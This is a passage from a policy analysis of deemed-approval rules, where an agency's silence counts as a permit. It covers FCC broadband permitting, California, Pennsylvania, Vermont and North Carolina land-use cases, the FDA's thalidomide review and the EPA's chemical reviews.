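For a planner, the last of these makes giving reasons more burdensome and so makes silence more attractive than a quick denial. The limit on extensions protects applicants from repeated requests for time, but it also stops a city from securing the 45 extra days that a difficult tower might need. An applicant who would rather have a proper decision can still give the city time by holding back the written notice that it has missed the deadline, because the request counts as granted only when the city receives that notice. The city has no guarantee that the applicant will do this. For applications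 to build on federal land, by contrast, the bill makes approval automatic on the day after the existing 270-day limit, with no notice required.

The bill cleared the committee by 26 votes to 24 in December 2025, with every Democrat opposed. In April 2026 the House Rules Committee postponed it before a full House vote (Broadband Breakfast, *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled*, 2026). The Senate's later permitting package included only a "narrow slice" of the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill*, 2026). On 1 December the House passed a permitting package and sent it to the president (Neenan, *House Passes Permitting Package*, 2026). The next day Rep. Buddy Carter said that his bill would not pass this session (Neenan, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*, 2026). Its prospects after that are poor because Democrats take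 control of Congress in January.

### What carriers and cities filed about delay

The FCC cites examples from four filers to illustrate delays in building wired networks. Crown Castle, which builds fibre and wireless infrastructure, reported that getting a permit for underground fibre from the Los Angeles transport department took nine months on average. T-Mobile described a city in Ohio where 70 people in 13 departments review each application. WISPA, a trade group of mostly small internet providers, wrote that permits can take months or years, and that in Ottawa County, Ohio, they expire 90 days after the county issues them. Intrepid, a fibre company, listed projects in four states that local requirements had delayed by months or years.

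The companies chose these cases themselves. An average for Los Angeles is more informative than a single bad example, but the FCC quotes it without saying how many permits it covers or how much of the nine months the city spent waiting for Crown Castle. In Intrepid's case, Minnesota authorities replied that the company had taken months to complete an application properly and that the city had never stopped communicating with it, which could be true even if Intrepid's account is also true.

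Some other examples are anonymous and so cannot be checked. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group of competing network providers, cited an unnamed provider in a western state that proposed a project for 20,000 locations in December 2023 and still had not completed it. INCOMPAS blamed the permitting agency's shifting demands and called such barriers "systemic". But ACA Connects, which also wants a deadline, told the FCC that its members find most state and local agencies responsive.

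Even when a delay is well documented, its length depends on the starting date. In a case the Second Circuit decided in 2002, the telephone company TCG had waited for a franchise from White Plains, New York. The trial court measured the wait as more than seven years from TCG's first request, a year and a half from its first request under a new ordinance, or just over half a year from its latest application. The appeals court held that the delays had unlawfully prohibited service. Under the 120-day proposal, TCG would have had a case from any of these starting dates, but a statistic on the average wait in White Plains would depend heavily on which one was used.

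Local governments also chose which evidence to submit. San Luis Obispo in California reported that permits to dig in or occupy a street took an average of 15 working days. The City of Arlington gave the most detailed figures that the FCC quotes, although they concern what companies do with their permits. It received an average of 65 wireless tower applications a year and approved all but one. Companies used only 20 of the permits and left 43 abandoned or incomplete. Of 609 wired-network applications a year, 447 led to completed projects and 146 to abandoned or incomplete ones. The city estimated that the wasted staff time cost about $35,000.

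These numbers weaken the idea that Arlington was blocking towers, but they do not show why companies gave up. A carrier may apply for more sites than it needs and build on the best ones, or it may drop a site because the permit came too late. Arlington says it approves applications quickly, which makes delay a less likely reason there.

Tillman Lay, a lawyer for 21 cities and counties, argued that the industry had collected few complaints given the number of local governments in the country (Neenan 2026, *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting*). Lay is right that the record doesn't give a total to compare the complaints against. But a company that needs next year's permit from the same office has a reason not to complain in public, so complaints are a poor measure of how many delays there were. The FCC could have asked a random sample of cities for the filing and decision dates of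 all their applications. Instead it invited comments, and the people most likely to respond were those with the worst stories or the best numbers.

The FCC based its choice of 120 days on the same record. Supporters of a deadline had proposed 30 to 150 days. The FCC chose a figure towards the long end because it was looking for the point at which delay effectively prohibits service, not how long a review should take. It tentatively concluded that delays of more than several months routinely have this effect, then asked companies for the exact day on which they had cancelled or reduced a project. This evidence would have been more useful before the FCC chose a number. Several states already set much shorter limits, such as 45 days in Michigan and 60 in Ohio and Hawaii. In its November replies, the industry mostly asked for 60 or 90 days.

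### Safety, authority and unfinished applications

Cities object most strongly on safety grounds. Laying fibre can mean digging up a street that already holds other utilities, closing it to traffic or hanging new cables overhead. In April 2026 the national associations of counties, mayors and cities told House leaders that Carter's bill put company profits ahead of "the safety and financial interests of the communities" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Local Governments Push Back on House Broadband Permitting Bill*, 2026).

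INCOMPAS replied that the cities had offered no evidence that 30 to 60 days was too short to check drawings, locate existing utilities and carry out inspections. It added that many agencies meet deadlines for more complicated permits, and that the accidents cities cite came from poor coordination, not lack of time. This is a reasonable answer to a city that leaves a file untouched for six months, but a weaker one to a city that is short of staff, which opponents of the bill give as a major reason for slow reviews. Arlington's lawyers add that other permit applicants have to wait when telecom companies go to the front of the line. This matches the prediction about applications without a clock, although the lawyers gave no waiting times to support it.

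Safety also matters more when the automatic consequence of a missed deadline is stronger. Under the FCC's 120-day proposal, a city that is still checking a trench on day 121 may have to defend its delay, but nobody may start digging without a permit. Under Carter's bill, the company could send its notice and treat the work as authorised. The industry's evidence that most reviews can finish on time does not settle what should happen to the few that cannot.

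The dispute over legal authority concerns two sections of the same law. Section 332, which covers wireless sites, requires a decision within a reasonable period. Section 253, which covers telecommunications in general, has no such requirement and only forbids local rules that effectively prohibit service. Local governments argue that Congress would not have needed the requirement in section 332 if a ban on prohibiting service already implied a deadline. The FCC suggests that section 332 may set a stricter standard for one kind of site, while section 253 covers any delay long enough to stop a company from offering service.

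The cities' argument is serious, and courts no longer give the FCC the deference that helped it in 2013. The FCC's position also has some support, because the Second Circuit treated the delay in White Plains as a prohibition. But a ruling on a delay that long does little to support a general presumption at 120 days. Another difficulty for the FCC is that broadband, the main purpose of most fibre projects, is not legally a telecommunications service. The FCC relies on the same fibre also being able to carry telephone calls.

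Cities and companies also disagree about who is to blame for incomplete applications. The village of Schaumburg, Illinois, unlike most local governments, supported a timetable, but it wanted the clock to start only once an application is complete. The industry objected that the city would then control when the clock starts. INCOMPAS proposed that the city promptly point out real gaps and that the clock resume, not restart, when the company fills them. The existing wireless rules start the clock when the application is filed and let the city pause it with a timely notice. This seems a fair compromise, but as the Cambridge case shows, a city can miss the chance to pause the clock and still deny the application for what is missing.

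### Whether deemed approval makes the difference

The two tracks resemble an experiment on the effect of deemed approval. On one, the company gets its permit if the city doesn't respond within 60 days, and the city has to sue to challenge it, while on the other the company has to sue. But if cities decide much faster on the deemed-approval track, the default might not be the reason.

But the applications differ as well. A request under section 6409(a) usually concerns a site the city has already reviewed, and the change must be small. The city may not refuse a request that qualifies, so there is little to debate at a public hearing. Even without a default, one would expect quicker decisions and fewer denials than for a new tower.

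Small cells on existing structures offer a fairer comparison with section 6409(a) requests, because both have a 60-day limit and neither needs a new tower. They differ mainly in what happens when the city misses the deadline and in the city's power to refuse. Even a perfect comparison of decision times therefore couldn't separate the effects of these two differences. It would also have to account for the type of structure, since a street light may never have held an antenna before.

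The FCC's discussion of delay gives no decision times, denial rates or numbers of deemed grants for either track. In 2025, seven years after the small-cell order, the agency was still asking whether the clocks had made the process more efficient and reduced litigation. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, reported that the number of small cells had grown by 110 per cent since 2018. This growth happened without a federal deemed grant, so it is not evidence that deemed approval is necessary. It doesn't show that the clocks worked either, because carriers were building their 5G networks in the same years, the 2018 order also limited fees, and at least 22 states had passed small-cell laws by April 2019. CTIA also told the FCC in September 2025 that its members still had trouble getting all their permits within the time limits.

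A change in the default for one group of applications would be much easier to study. If the FCC deemed late small-cell requests granted from a certain date and kept the 60-day deadline, researchers could compare the same cities before and after, with section 6409(a) requests as a control. They would need the date of the first filing, every notice of missing documents, every extension and the final decision, including denials and later approvals of the same site. Without the denials and extensions, a city that refused every request on day 59 would appear efficient.

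## Court cases on deemed approval of building and land-use permits

Lawsuits cannot supply the decision times and denial rates missing from the FCC's record. If a city hurries to decide on day 59 because of the clock, or decides on day 40 as it would have anyway, there is no court case to report. Cases reach a judge only when something went wrong and somebody had enough at stake to pay a lawyer. But they do show whether an applicant can actually build once the deadline has passed, which statistics on decision times usually miss, and in several California cases the applicant could not.

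### California's Permit Streamlining Act

California passed the Permit Streamlining Act in 1977 to speed up decisions on development projects. Cities and counties must publish a checklist of what an application needs. They have 30 calendar days after receiving an application to say in writing whether it is complete. HCD's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state's housing department, explains that the city may ask only for items that were on the checklist when the developer applied. If the developer resubmits, the city cannot ask for anything it left out the first time. The department told Berkeley in 2023 that weekends, holidays and city hall closures count towards the 30 days.

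The California Environmental Quality Act requires agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The decision clock starts only when the agency has done so, which means that a complete application does not usually start it. The agency may find that a small project is exempt. A project that might do serious harm needs a full environmental impact report, and one in between may need only a negative declaration, a shorter document concluding that significant harm is unlikely.

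| Step | Time limit | If the city is late |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | 30 days from filing | The application counts as complete |
| Decide an appeal against a finding that it is incomplete | 60 days from the appeal | The application counts as complete |
| Finish the environmental review | Up to a year, but hard to enforce | The decision clock does not start |
| Decide on an exempt project | 60 days from the exemption | Deemed approval |
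| Decide on housing that needed a full report | 90 days from the report's certification, or 60 if at least 49 per cent of the homes are affordable | Deemed approval |

Cities can use environmental review to avoid the deadline for deciding on a project. Ellinwood, in *Mahon v. County of San Mateo*, a 2006 article for a land-use law firm, explains that courts had treated the time limits for environmental review as goals because missing them had no specific consequence. Many agencies approved the environmental document and the project at the same meeting, so the decision clock started only when the decision was made. But an agency that quickly found a project exempt faced a 60-day deadline. The act therefore gave cities a reason to avoid the fastest kind of review. Ellinwood doubted that deemed approval could fix this, since environmental review is meant to identify harm before anyone approves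 the project.

The legislature dealt with part of the problem in 2025 by passing AB 130. Cities now generally have 60 days from a complete application to decide on ministerial housing projects, which officials must judge against fixed standards without discretion. For these projects, a city can no longer delay the clock by delaying an environmental finding.

Another 2025 law, AB 1007, applies to agencies that must approve a project after the city does, such as a water district that must agree to connect new homes. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Public Law Update* (2026) reports that the law cuts these agencies' deadline from 90 to 45 days for housing and some mixed-use projects. The California Coastal Commission and its counterpart for San Francisco Bay still have 90 days.

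AB 301 covers state departments' review of building, grading and similar permits after a housing project has its main approval. Cities already had 30 business days to review such permits for projects of up to 25 homes, and 60 for larger ones. A city that misses the deadline violates the Housing Accountability Act, a state law that limits cities' power to block housing, but the applicant does not automatically get the permit. *AB 301* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's analysis of the bill as it stood that March, describes the same deadlines for state departments, but with permits deemed approved if a department misses them. A department could avoid the deadline by finding in writing, before it passed, that the permit might harm public health or safety and that the review needed more time.

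### A shopping project in Venice

In the 1980s, the act's decision deadlines ran from the date the city accepted the application. The city had six months to decide if the project needed a negative declaration and a year if it needed a full report. Los Angeles accepted the applications for a retail project on Venice's Ocean Front Walk in October 1988 and January 1989, and held a public hearing in April 1989. The planning department took until February 1990 to complete its initial environmental study and never finalised the negative declaration.

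The Los Angeles City Attorney concluded that a developer's project had been approved by operation of law under the Permit Streamlining Act. In July 1990 the zoning administrator issued a letter approving all six permits and variances the project needed, without conditions. *Is Permit Streamlining Act a New Protection Or a False Hope?* (Bronowski, 1991) describes this as the first time a developer in Los Angeles had successfully invoked the act.

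Local opponents sued and also appealed to the city's Board of Zoning Appeals. The state Attorney General's office argued at the hearing that the act was never meant to override environmental review. The board sided with the opponents and sent the project back for full processing. By January 1991, more than two years after the city had accepted the first applications, the developer still had no usable permit and was expected to sue.

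Two appeals court rulings from 1990 show how narrow the remedy was. *Orsi v. City Council of Salinas* upheld an automatic approval, but relied on the fact that the planning commission had already adopted a negative declaration. *Land Waste Management v. Contra Costa County* held that the act does not apply to a project that conflicts with the general plan or the zoning. If a developer needs both a rezoning and a permit, the city can therefore delay the permit for as long as it delays the rezoning.

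Los Angeles responded to the Venice case by refusing to accept applications for development permits until the applicant had environmental clearance. Bronowski adds that other cities delayed acceptance by asking for more and more detailed information. One would expect these tactics from a reviewer who controls when the clock starts. They also make it hard to tell why no Los Angeles developer had used the act successfully in 13 years. The city may have met nearly all its deadlines, or the clock may rarely have run out on a project that qualified.

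### Notice to the neighbours

A new house can block a neighbour's view or reduce the value of her home. In *Horn v. County of Ventura* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that neighbours have a constitutional right to notice and a chance to be heard before officials approve a discretionary project that would substantially deprive them of property rights. The county had only posted environmental documents in public buildings and mailed notices on request. The court instead required notice "reasonably calculated to afford affected persons the realistic opportunity to protect their interests".

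*Horn* did not settle what happens when nobody makes a decision. In *Palmer v. City of Ojai* (1986), the city argued that deemed approval without public notice would violate the neighbours' rights. The Court of Appeal left the constitutional question open and held that the city could not rely on its own failure to give notice. The legislature responded in 1987 by making deemed approval conditional on the public notice required by law. If the agency did not give notice, the applicant could give it, with a warning that the project would be approved unless the agency acted within 60 days.

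This condition decided *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006). Mahon applied in early 1999 for design permits for two houses. County staff found the projects exempt and approved them in time, but withdrew the approvals that October because they had not notified nearby owners. They then sent notices that described the houses and invited comments, and approved the permits again almost a year later. Neighbours appealed, and in January 2001 the planning commission ruled in their favour. That August, the county's board of supervisors sent the case back to the commission to consider a redesign, and more than two years passed without a decision.

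In February 2004, Mahon's attorney wrote to the county that the deadline had passed long before and the houses were therefore approved. The commission, which had left the permits undecided until then, denied them. One case cannot show that the letter provoked the denial, particularly since the commission had already sided with the neighbours in 2001.

The appeals court held that the houses were not deemed approved, because the notices had not said that this could happen if the county failed to act in time. Mahon could have sued to make the county send a proper notice, or sent one himself. Ellinwood points out that the neighbours had known about the project, submitted comments and won an appeal. The missing warning would have alerted both them and the county to the deadline, and the county could then have issued a denial within the 60 days.

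A later appeals court was less strict about notice in *Linovitz Capo Shores LLC v. California Coastal Commission* (2021). The commission argued that permits could not be deemed approved because the public had not received the required notice. The court held that ordinary notice of the public hearing was enough, and that a warning about deemed approval "might be informative" but was unnecessary to protect anyone's property. This is hard to reconcile with *Mahon*, although the commission's staff had published the deadline in bold type three weeks before the hearing. AB 130 removed the 1987 notice condition from the act in mid-2025.

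A dispute over one house shows what neighbours can lose when nobody mentions the deadline. In *Rose Wills and Michael Marzolla, Petitioners v. Respondent City of Santa Barbara* (2025), a tentative ruling from Santa Barbara Superior Court, the couple next door tried to overturn a deemed approval. City staff had found the owner's application complete and the project exempt on 1 December 2022, which gave the city 60 days to decide. The design board approved the design on day 47, but the owner could not build until the board also gave final approval to the construction drawings. The neighbours appealed against the design approval, which paused the clock, and the city council rejected their appeal on 1 August 2023. By the owner's count, the city then had four days left, so the deadline passed on 5 August.

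The board granted final approval in April 2024, but the planning commission overturned it in June by 7 votes to 0. The board approved revised plans in October, the neighbours appealed again, and the commission was due to continue hearing that appeal on 16 January 2025. On 10 January the owner's lawyer wrote that the city had missed its deadline and had held far more than the five hearings that state law allows for a housing project. Three days later the City Attorney's office agreed and cancelled the hearing. If the owner's count is right, the house had been deemed approved ten months before the commission's June vote, though nobody seems to have noticed at the time.

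The court rejected all the neighbours' claims:

- The city could not divide its review into stages and restart the deadline at each one, so it had missed the deadline.
- Due process did not entitle the neighbours to advance notice or a hearing before the deadline took effect, because the approval was automatic and involved no discretion. They had already submitted comments, spoken at hearings and filed three appeals.
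- The court did not have to decide whether exceeding the five-hearing limit also leads to deemed approval, although it suggested that nothing else would make the limit effective.

The neighbours had pointed out that, when the city attorney wrote the letter, the 1987 notice condition was still in force. The court did not address this in its conclusions. The neighbours also cited *Save Lafayette v. City of Lafayette* (2022), in which an appeals court held that a city that misses the act's deadline still has the power to act on an application. On that view, the commission could still have decided their appeal on 16 January. A trial court's tentative ruling does not bind other judges, so a neighbour in another county could still make both arguments.

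### Pennsylvania and Vermont

Pennsylvania's courts have been more willing to deem a permit approved when a reviewer misses a step. Justice Michael Musmanno of the state's Supreme Court once justified deemed approval as a cure for "luxurious lolling while spiders of inattention spin webs of indifference". Junker and Jewart (2024), lawyers who advise municipalities, describe two rulings by the Commonwealth Court, an appeals court, in the first week of June 2024.

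In *Folk v. Mifflin Township Zoning Hearing Board*, a farm owner applied for a variance to run a wedding venue. State law requires a zoning board to open its hearing within 60 days of receiving such an application, to hold each later session within 45 days of the previous one, and to decide within 45 days of the last session. The board did not open the hearing in time, and the court held that the variance was deemed approved.

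In *CRG Services Management v. Lowhill Township*, the township voted to deny a warehouse plan. Its denial letter gave the reason as "[r]ecommendations from [the township] Planning Commission and Engineer". State law requires a denial to list the defects in the plan and cite the provisions it fails to meet. The letter did neither, and it did not formally incorporate the engineer's letter, which might have supplied the missing details. The court held that the plan was deemed approved.

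The Lowhill ruling makes a rushed denial riskier in Pennsylvania, because a developer can win approval for her warehouse if the denial gives a stock sentence instead of real reasons. Under Minnesota's 60-day rule, by contrast, a timely denial stands even if the written reasons come late. Even in Pennsylvania, sending the decision to the applicant late does not by itself lead to approval if the zoning board eventually supplies proper findings. Junker and Jewart also note that the law generally disfavours deemed approvals, and that an applicant has to go to court or publish a notice to perfect one.

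In Vermont, a local board must issue its decision within 45 days after it adjourns the hearing, or the application is approved on day 46. *Deso Luduc Deemed Approval*, a 2015 trial ruling by the Vermont Superior Court, involved a developer who wanted to build 12 homes on a reclaimed sand pit in Highgate. A neighbour raised concerns about the water table and trees buried on the site. The town's board asked the developer to pay for an independent engineer, as local rules allowed. The developer refused and asked the board to close the hearing and decide. The board kept the hearing open, and the developer claimed deemed approval.

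The court held that the clock had never started, because the board had not closed the evidence or adjourned the hearing. It relied on Vermont Supreme Court decisions that read the deemed-approval remedy narrowly. The Supreme Court refused in *In re Newton Enterprises* (1998) to apply the statute in a "wooden fashion" and weighed its purpose against public safety and welfare. *In re Morrill House* (2011) limited the remedy to late decisions that result from "protracted deliberations". The trial court had earlier suggested, however, that a board cannot keep a hearing open merely to avoid the deadline.

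The judge said that the board "likely should have" denied the application once the developer refused to pay. A stricter reading of the deadline would have forced the board to do that or lose control of the project. Under the narrow reading, the board could wait for an answer about the water table, which could leave the developer without a decision for a long time.

The two states' statutes explain part of the contrast. Pennsylvania limits the time both before and after the hearing, while the Vermont provision limits only the time after it. A Vermont board that never opened a hearing on a wedding venue would therefore not have missed the 45-day deadline. Two Pennsylvania approvals in one week don't show that deemed approvals are common there, because the lawyers who wrote about them chose the cases as warnings to municipalities.

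### Can an expired clock replace a vote?

Neighbours and voters have reason to object to deemed approval even when the project is harmless, because a clerk who mislays a file can bind people who had no part in the mistake. If the project never reached a hearing, they may first learn of it when construction starts.

This complaint is strongest when the missing decision is political. In 2026, North Carolina's Senate passed SB 1047, which would apply deemed approval to rezonings in places with at least 20,000 people. Overcash describes the bill's terms in *Rezoning should require a vote, not an expired clock*. A local government would have seven days to check that an application is complete, then staged periods for staff review and the applicant's responses, and a final 90 days to decide. Any extension would need the applicant's consent and could last no more than six months. If the deadline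 passed without a decision, the rezoning would be approved automatically.

In North Carolina, a rezoning is a legislative act. The elected board must publish notice, hold a hearing, consult the planning board, explain whether the change is reasonable and consistent with its plans, and adopt an ordinance. Overcash, who runs a government relations firm, objects that the bill does not say how any of this would happen if nobody votes. Approval without a vote could also cause trouble for the applicant, because a bank or a later buyer might want proof of when the clock started, whether it paused, and which version of the application became law. The last question arose in the Santa Barbara case, where the approval took effect in August 2023 by the owner's count, but the city accepted plans from October 2024.

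It is unclear whether SB 1047's clock became law. The legislature passed a different bill with the same title, SB 445. Carolina Journal's *NC lawmakers send sweeping regulatory reform bill to Stein's desk* describes that bill as requiring larger cities to allow backyard cottages and making it easier to turn commercial property into housing. Mondaq's *North Carolina Joins Broader Shift Away From State Agency Deference* reports that the governor signed SB 445 on 11 August.

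Supporters of deemed approval can reply that indefinite delay also denies people a hearing. Mahon waited nearly six years for permission to build two houses. He got no permit, and for most of that time he had no refusal to challenge, while his neighbours kept things as they were. Ellinwood asks what became of the applicant's own right to due process.

Neighbours bound by a default have sometimes already been heard. The Santa Barbara couple had objected at one hearing after another, but they never got a ruling on their last appeal, which repeated objections that had persuaded the commission unanimously seven months before. Being allowed to speak does little good if nobody has to weigh what was said, and the same is true for an applicant whose hearing is always postponed to another month.

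One compromise limits deemed approval to permits that depend on objective standards, such as a maximum height or a minimum distance from the boundary. Overcash accepts that a strong default has "some logic" there. The elected board has already made the political choice by adopting the standards, and anyone can check later whether a building meets them. California's act has long excluded rezonings and changes to general plans for a similar reason. But deemed approval is also least necessary for objective permits, because a judge can apply the same standards and order the city to issue the permit. With a rezoning, a judge can usually order only a vote. The argument for a default on objective permits therefore depends mostly on how slow and expensive courts are. Ellinwood estimated that a California case that goes to appeal takes two to four years, which is too long for most builders to wait.

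For rezonings, Overcash would keep the deadline but change the consequence of missing it. The local government would have to refund the fee, complete the remaining steps on a fast schedule and put the application to a vote. If the board still did not vote, the applicant could ask a court to order a vote. Her case would take priority over others, and she would have her legal fees paid. This protects the board's authority, but a board determined to reject the rezoning could still vote no. The remedy is therefore enough for an applicant who only wants a decision, but one who suspects she will be refused would prefer SB 1047.

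### Damages for unlawful delay

A city may also have to pay for the delay. *Wei Shi v. City of Palos Verdes Estates*, decided on 23 October 2026, concerned a homeowner near Los Angeles who applied in 2020 for a permit to build an accessory dwelling unit, a small second home on the same plot. State law gives cities 60 days to approve a complete application that meets objective standards. According to the homeowner, the city instead demanded a conditional use permit, a discretionary review and design approval from the local homeowners' association. It issued the permit in 2023. He claims to have lost more than one million dollars through higher building costs, interest, design fees, lost use and a fall in the property's value.

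California makes public bodies liable if they breach a mandatory duty that the legislature created to protect people from a particular kind of injury. The city argued that the housing law was meant to increase the supply of homes, not to protect one owner's investment, and the trial court dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the homeowner had stated a valid claim because the law imposes a mandatory duty to consider and approve qualifying permits promptly and without discretion, and applicants are its direct beneficiaries. The Legal 500's *Cities That Ignore Ministerial Streamlining Requirements For Housing Can Be Sued* (2026) argues that the same reasoning should apply to California's other laws on ministerial housing approvals.

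The Chinese-language World Journal's *華男蓋ADU被卡逾3年 向市府索賠百萬 竟有逆轉* reports that the ruling only lets the homeowner's lawsuit continue. He has not won any money yet and still has to prove that the city delayed unlawfully and that the delay caused his losses. The city can ask the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

Damages compensate the applicant for delay that has already happened, which a court order to decide does not, and they do so without allowing an unreviewed building next to someone's house. But the applicant has to finance the delay herself and may not recover the money for years. If she wins, local taxpayers will probably pay, and the official who delayed the decision may not be affected.

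Whether making cities pay for late decisions would encourage rushed denials depends on the kind of permit. In *Wei Shi*, the city had a duty to approve any application that met the standards, so quickly denying a qualifying application would presumably breach that duty too. A city has no such duty to approve a rezoning or a discretionary permit. If a legislature made cities pay for late decisions on those, a planner who still hadn't read an application just before the deadline could deny it so that the city wouldn't have to pay.

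## Changes of the default: laws that switched silence between approval and refusal

A legislature sometimes changes whether an agency's silence counts as approval or refusal, while the agency and the type of application stay the same. This allows a before-and-after comparison, but legislatures usually make other changes at the same time. In the United States, Congress ended automatic approval for new drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. In 2013, France changed the meaning of silence from refusal to acceptance for many requests to public authorities.

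### How Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market

A 1938 law required American companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The law also let the agency postpone that date to 180 days after filing, which is probably why the Heritage Foundation's critical account, *The Drug Regulation Act*, gives the limit as 180 days.

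The William S. Merrell Company applied on 12 September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been sold in West Germany since 1957. According to Warsh (2018), the FDA considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. In an oral history interview for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill. The agency then had only 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs, and several worked half-time.

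Kelsey also said that on day 59 of every application, reviewers got a reminder to make sure a letter had gone to the company if anything worried them. Otherwise a drug could go on sale because somebody had forgotten about it, which she understood had happened once. A reviewer could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each reviewed part of the file, and a serious gap in any part was enough. But the letter had to list specific deficiencies, and Kelsey said it was "not sporting" to ignore a file and then send the letter just as the 60 days ran out.

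The thalidomide review went as follows:

- **November 1960.** Kelsey wrote to Merrell on the 10th that the application was incomplete. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she listed gaps in the animal and human studies and the lack of work on long-term safety. If the FDA had received the application on its date, this was day 59. A new 60 days began.
- **January 1961.** The chemist still had open questions. Merrell sent more material during the review, and the reviewers found more deficiencies.
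- **February 1961.** At about this time, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful tingling in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. The FDA asked Merrell for more proof of safety and told it to question the American doctors who were testing the drug.
- **May 1961.** Kelsey wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known about the nerve damage without openly disclosing it. The FDA also asked about pregnancy, because a drug that harmed an adult's nerves within months might harm a fetus exposed for nine.
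- **September 1961.** Merrell held a conference with its own investigators to persuade the FDA. Nobody there had data showing that the drug was safe in pregnancy.
- **November 1961.** Merrell told the FDA on the 30th that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

The application had been pending for almost 18 months under a 60-day rule. The historian John Swann explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the clock reset several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence of safety.

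Theory predicts that a reviewer facing automatic approval will find more applications incomplete, and Kelsey repeatedly found this one incomplete. But she also had good reason to, since many of the doctors' reports in it were testimonials rather than studies. She did not foresee the birth defects, and later said that she had objected mainly because there was no evidence that the drug was safe.

Henninger's *Drug Lag*, an encyclopedia entry critical of the FDA, argues that the existing rules allowed the agency to catch thalidomide and that the 60-day system had "worked without significant incident". The case does show that a determined reviewer could stop a bad drug under automatic approval. But Kelsey, the reviewer, had to send a new and specific objection before each deadline, in an office with about a dozen medical officers. If she had forgotten one letter, thalidomide would have gone on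 sale, and she recalled that withdrawing an approval was slow and tedious.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Since the 1962 amendments, a company has had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, even if the agency misses its deadline. An FDA anniversary brochure says the agency got 180 days to decide, or longer if the review required it.

Reviews became much longer, and by the late 1980s they took well over two years on average. Critics blamed the amendments for a "drug lag", in which American patients waited for medicines that were already available in Europe. (The FDA now works to target dates, but missing one does not approve the drug.)

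The new default cannot explain all of this, because the same law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) has separate sections on effectiveness, records of experience with new drugs and the clearance procedure. Companies that had previously needed evidence of safety now also had to run trials showing a benefit, and the FDA had to read the results. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide application as about four volumes, each the size of a big-city phone book. By the time of her interview, applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes or more, partly because of the detail needed to prove both safety and effectiveness.

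If Congress had required proof of effectiveness but kept the 60-day rule, reviewers could hardly have read these applications in time. They would probably have declared most of them incomplete, some more than once, and the wait might have been almost as long. The new default mattered most for applications that nobody had read. A shortage of reviewers had put patients at risk from unexamined drugs before 1962, but afterwards it kept good drugs from patients and cost companies sales.

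### Why a clinical trial can start after 30 days of silence

American law still treats silence as permission at an earlier stage. Under section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA the required information, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold.

The 30-day wait gave the FDA a chance to object, which it did not have when Merrell was testing thalidomide. At that time a company could send an experimental drug to doctors without first asking the FDA. Merrell gave Kelsey the names of 30 or 40 investigators, and the agency learned only after the company had withdrawn its application that about a thousand more people had received the drug. Some doctors had been told that thalidomide would soon be on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The wait came after the 1962 reforms, and Congress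 wrote it into the statute in 1997.

The argument for keeping this default is that a mistake usually does less harm in a trial than on the open market. A trial typically begins with a few volunteers who know the drug is experimental. Doctors monitor them, and an ethics board has reviewed the plan. The FDA can also stop a trial after the 30 days have passed. In the planner's terms, the expected harm is lower and she can still get more time later. This argument is weaker for a drug whose first dose could cause permanent injury, because a hold on day 31 may come too late for the first volunteer.

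### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new industrial chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production 90 days after giving notice unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency issued formal determinations on about 20 per cent of submissions and "dropped" the other 80 per cent from further review, allowing them to go to market.

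When the EPA dropped a chemical from review, it had screened it and decided not to go further, and letting the deadline pass was the easiest way to approve it. When the agency did have concerns, companies often gave way. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts about 40,000 premanufacture notices since 1979. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders, which let a company proceed under agreed restrictions, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices when they faced regulatory action. In about 300 cases, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*, companies agreed to suspend the review and do more testing. The figures exclude chemicals that companies never submitted because they expected trouble, but they show that the EPA could get more time by consent even when silence favoured the applicant.

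The Lautenberg Act reversed the default: the EPA must now make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before production can start. The act took effect on 22 June 2016, the day the president signed it. EPA (2016) reported that several hundred chemicals were under review at the time. A law firm's article, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, reports that the agency restarted 334 reviews and that about 600 submissions were waiting by January 2017.

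The following figures on premanufacture notices come from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They are grouped by the year the EPA finished each review.

| Year | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 39 of 322 |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 56 of 207 |
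| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 239 of 292 |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 130 of 237 |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 36 of 85 |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 90% | 4 of 20 |

GAO reports that 66 per cent of reviews in the second half of 2016 were finished within 90 days. That figure covers only the first 192 days of the new law, too short a period for many long reviews to appear in it. A better figure for the old system is the 80 per cent of chemicals that the EPA used to drop from review, whose makers could generally start production on day 91.

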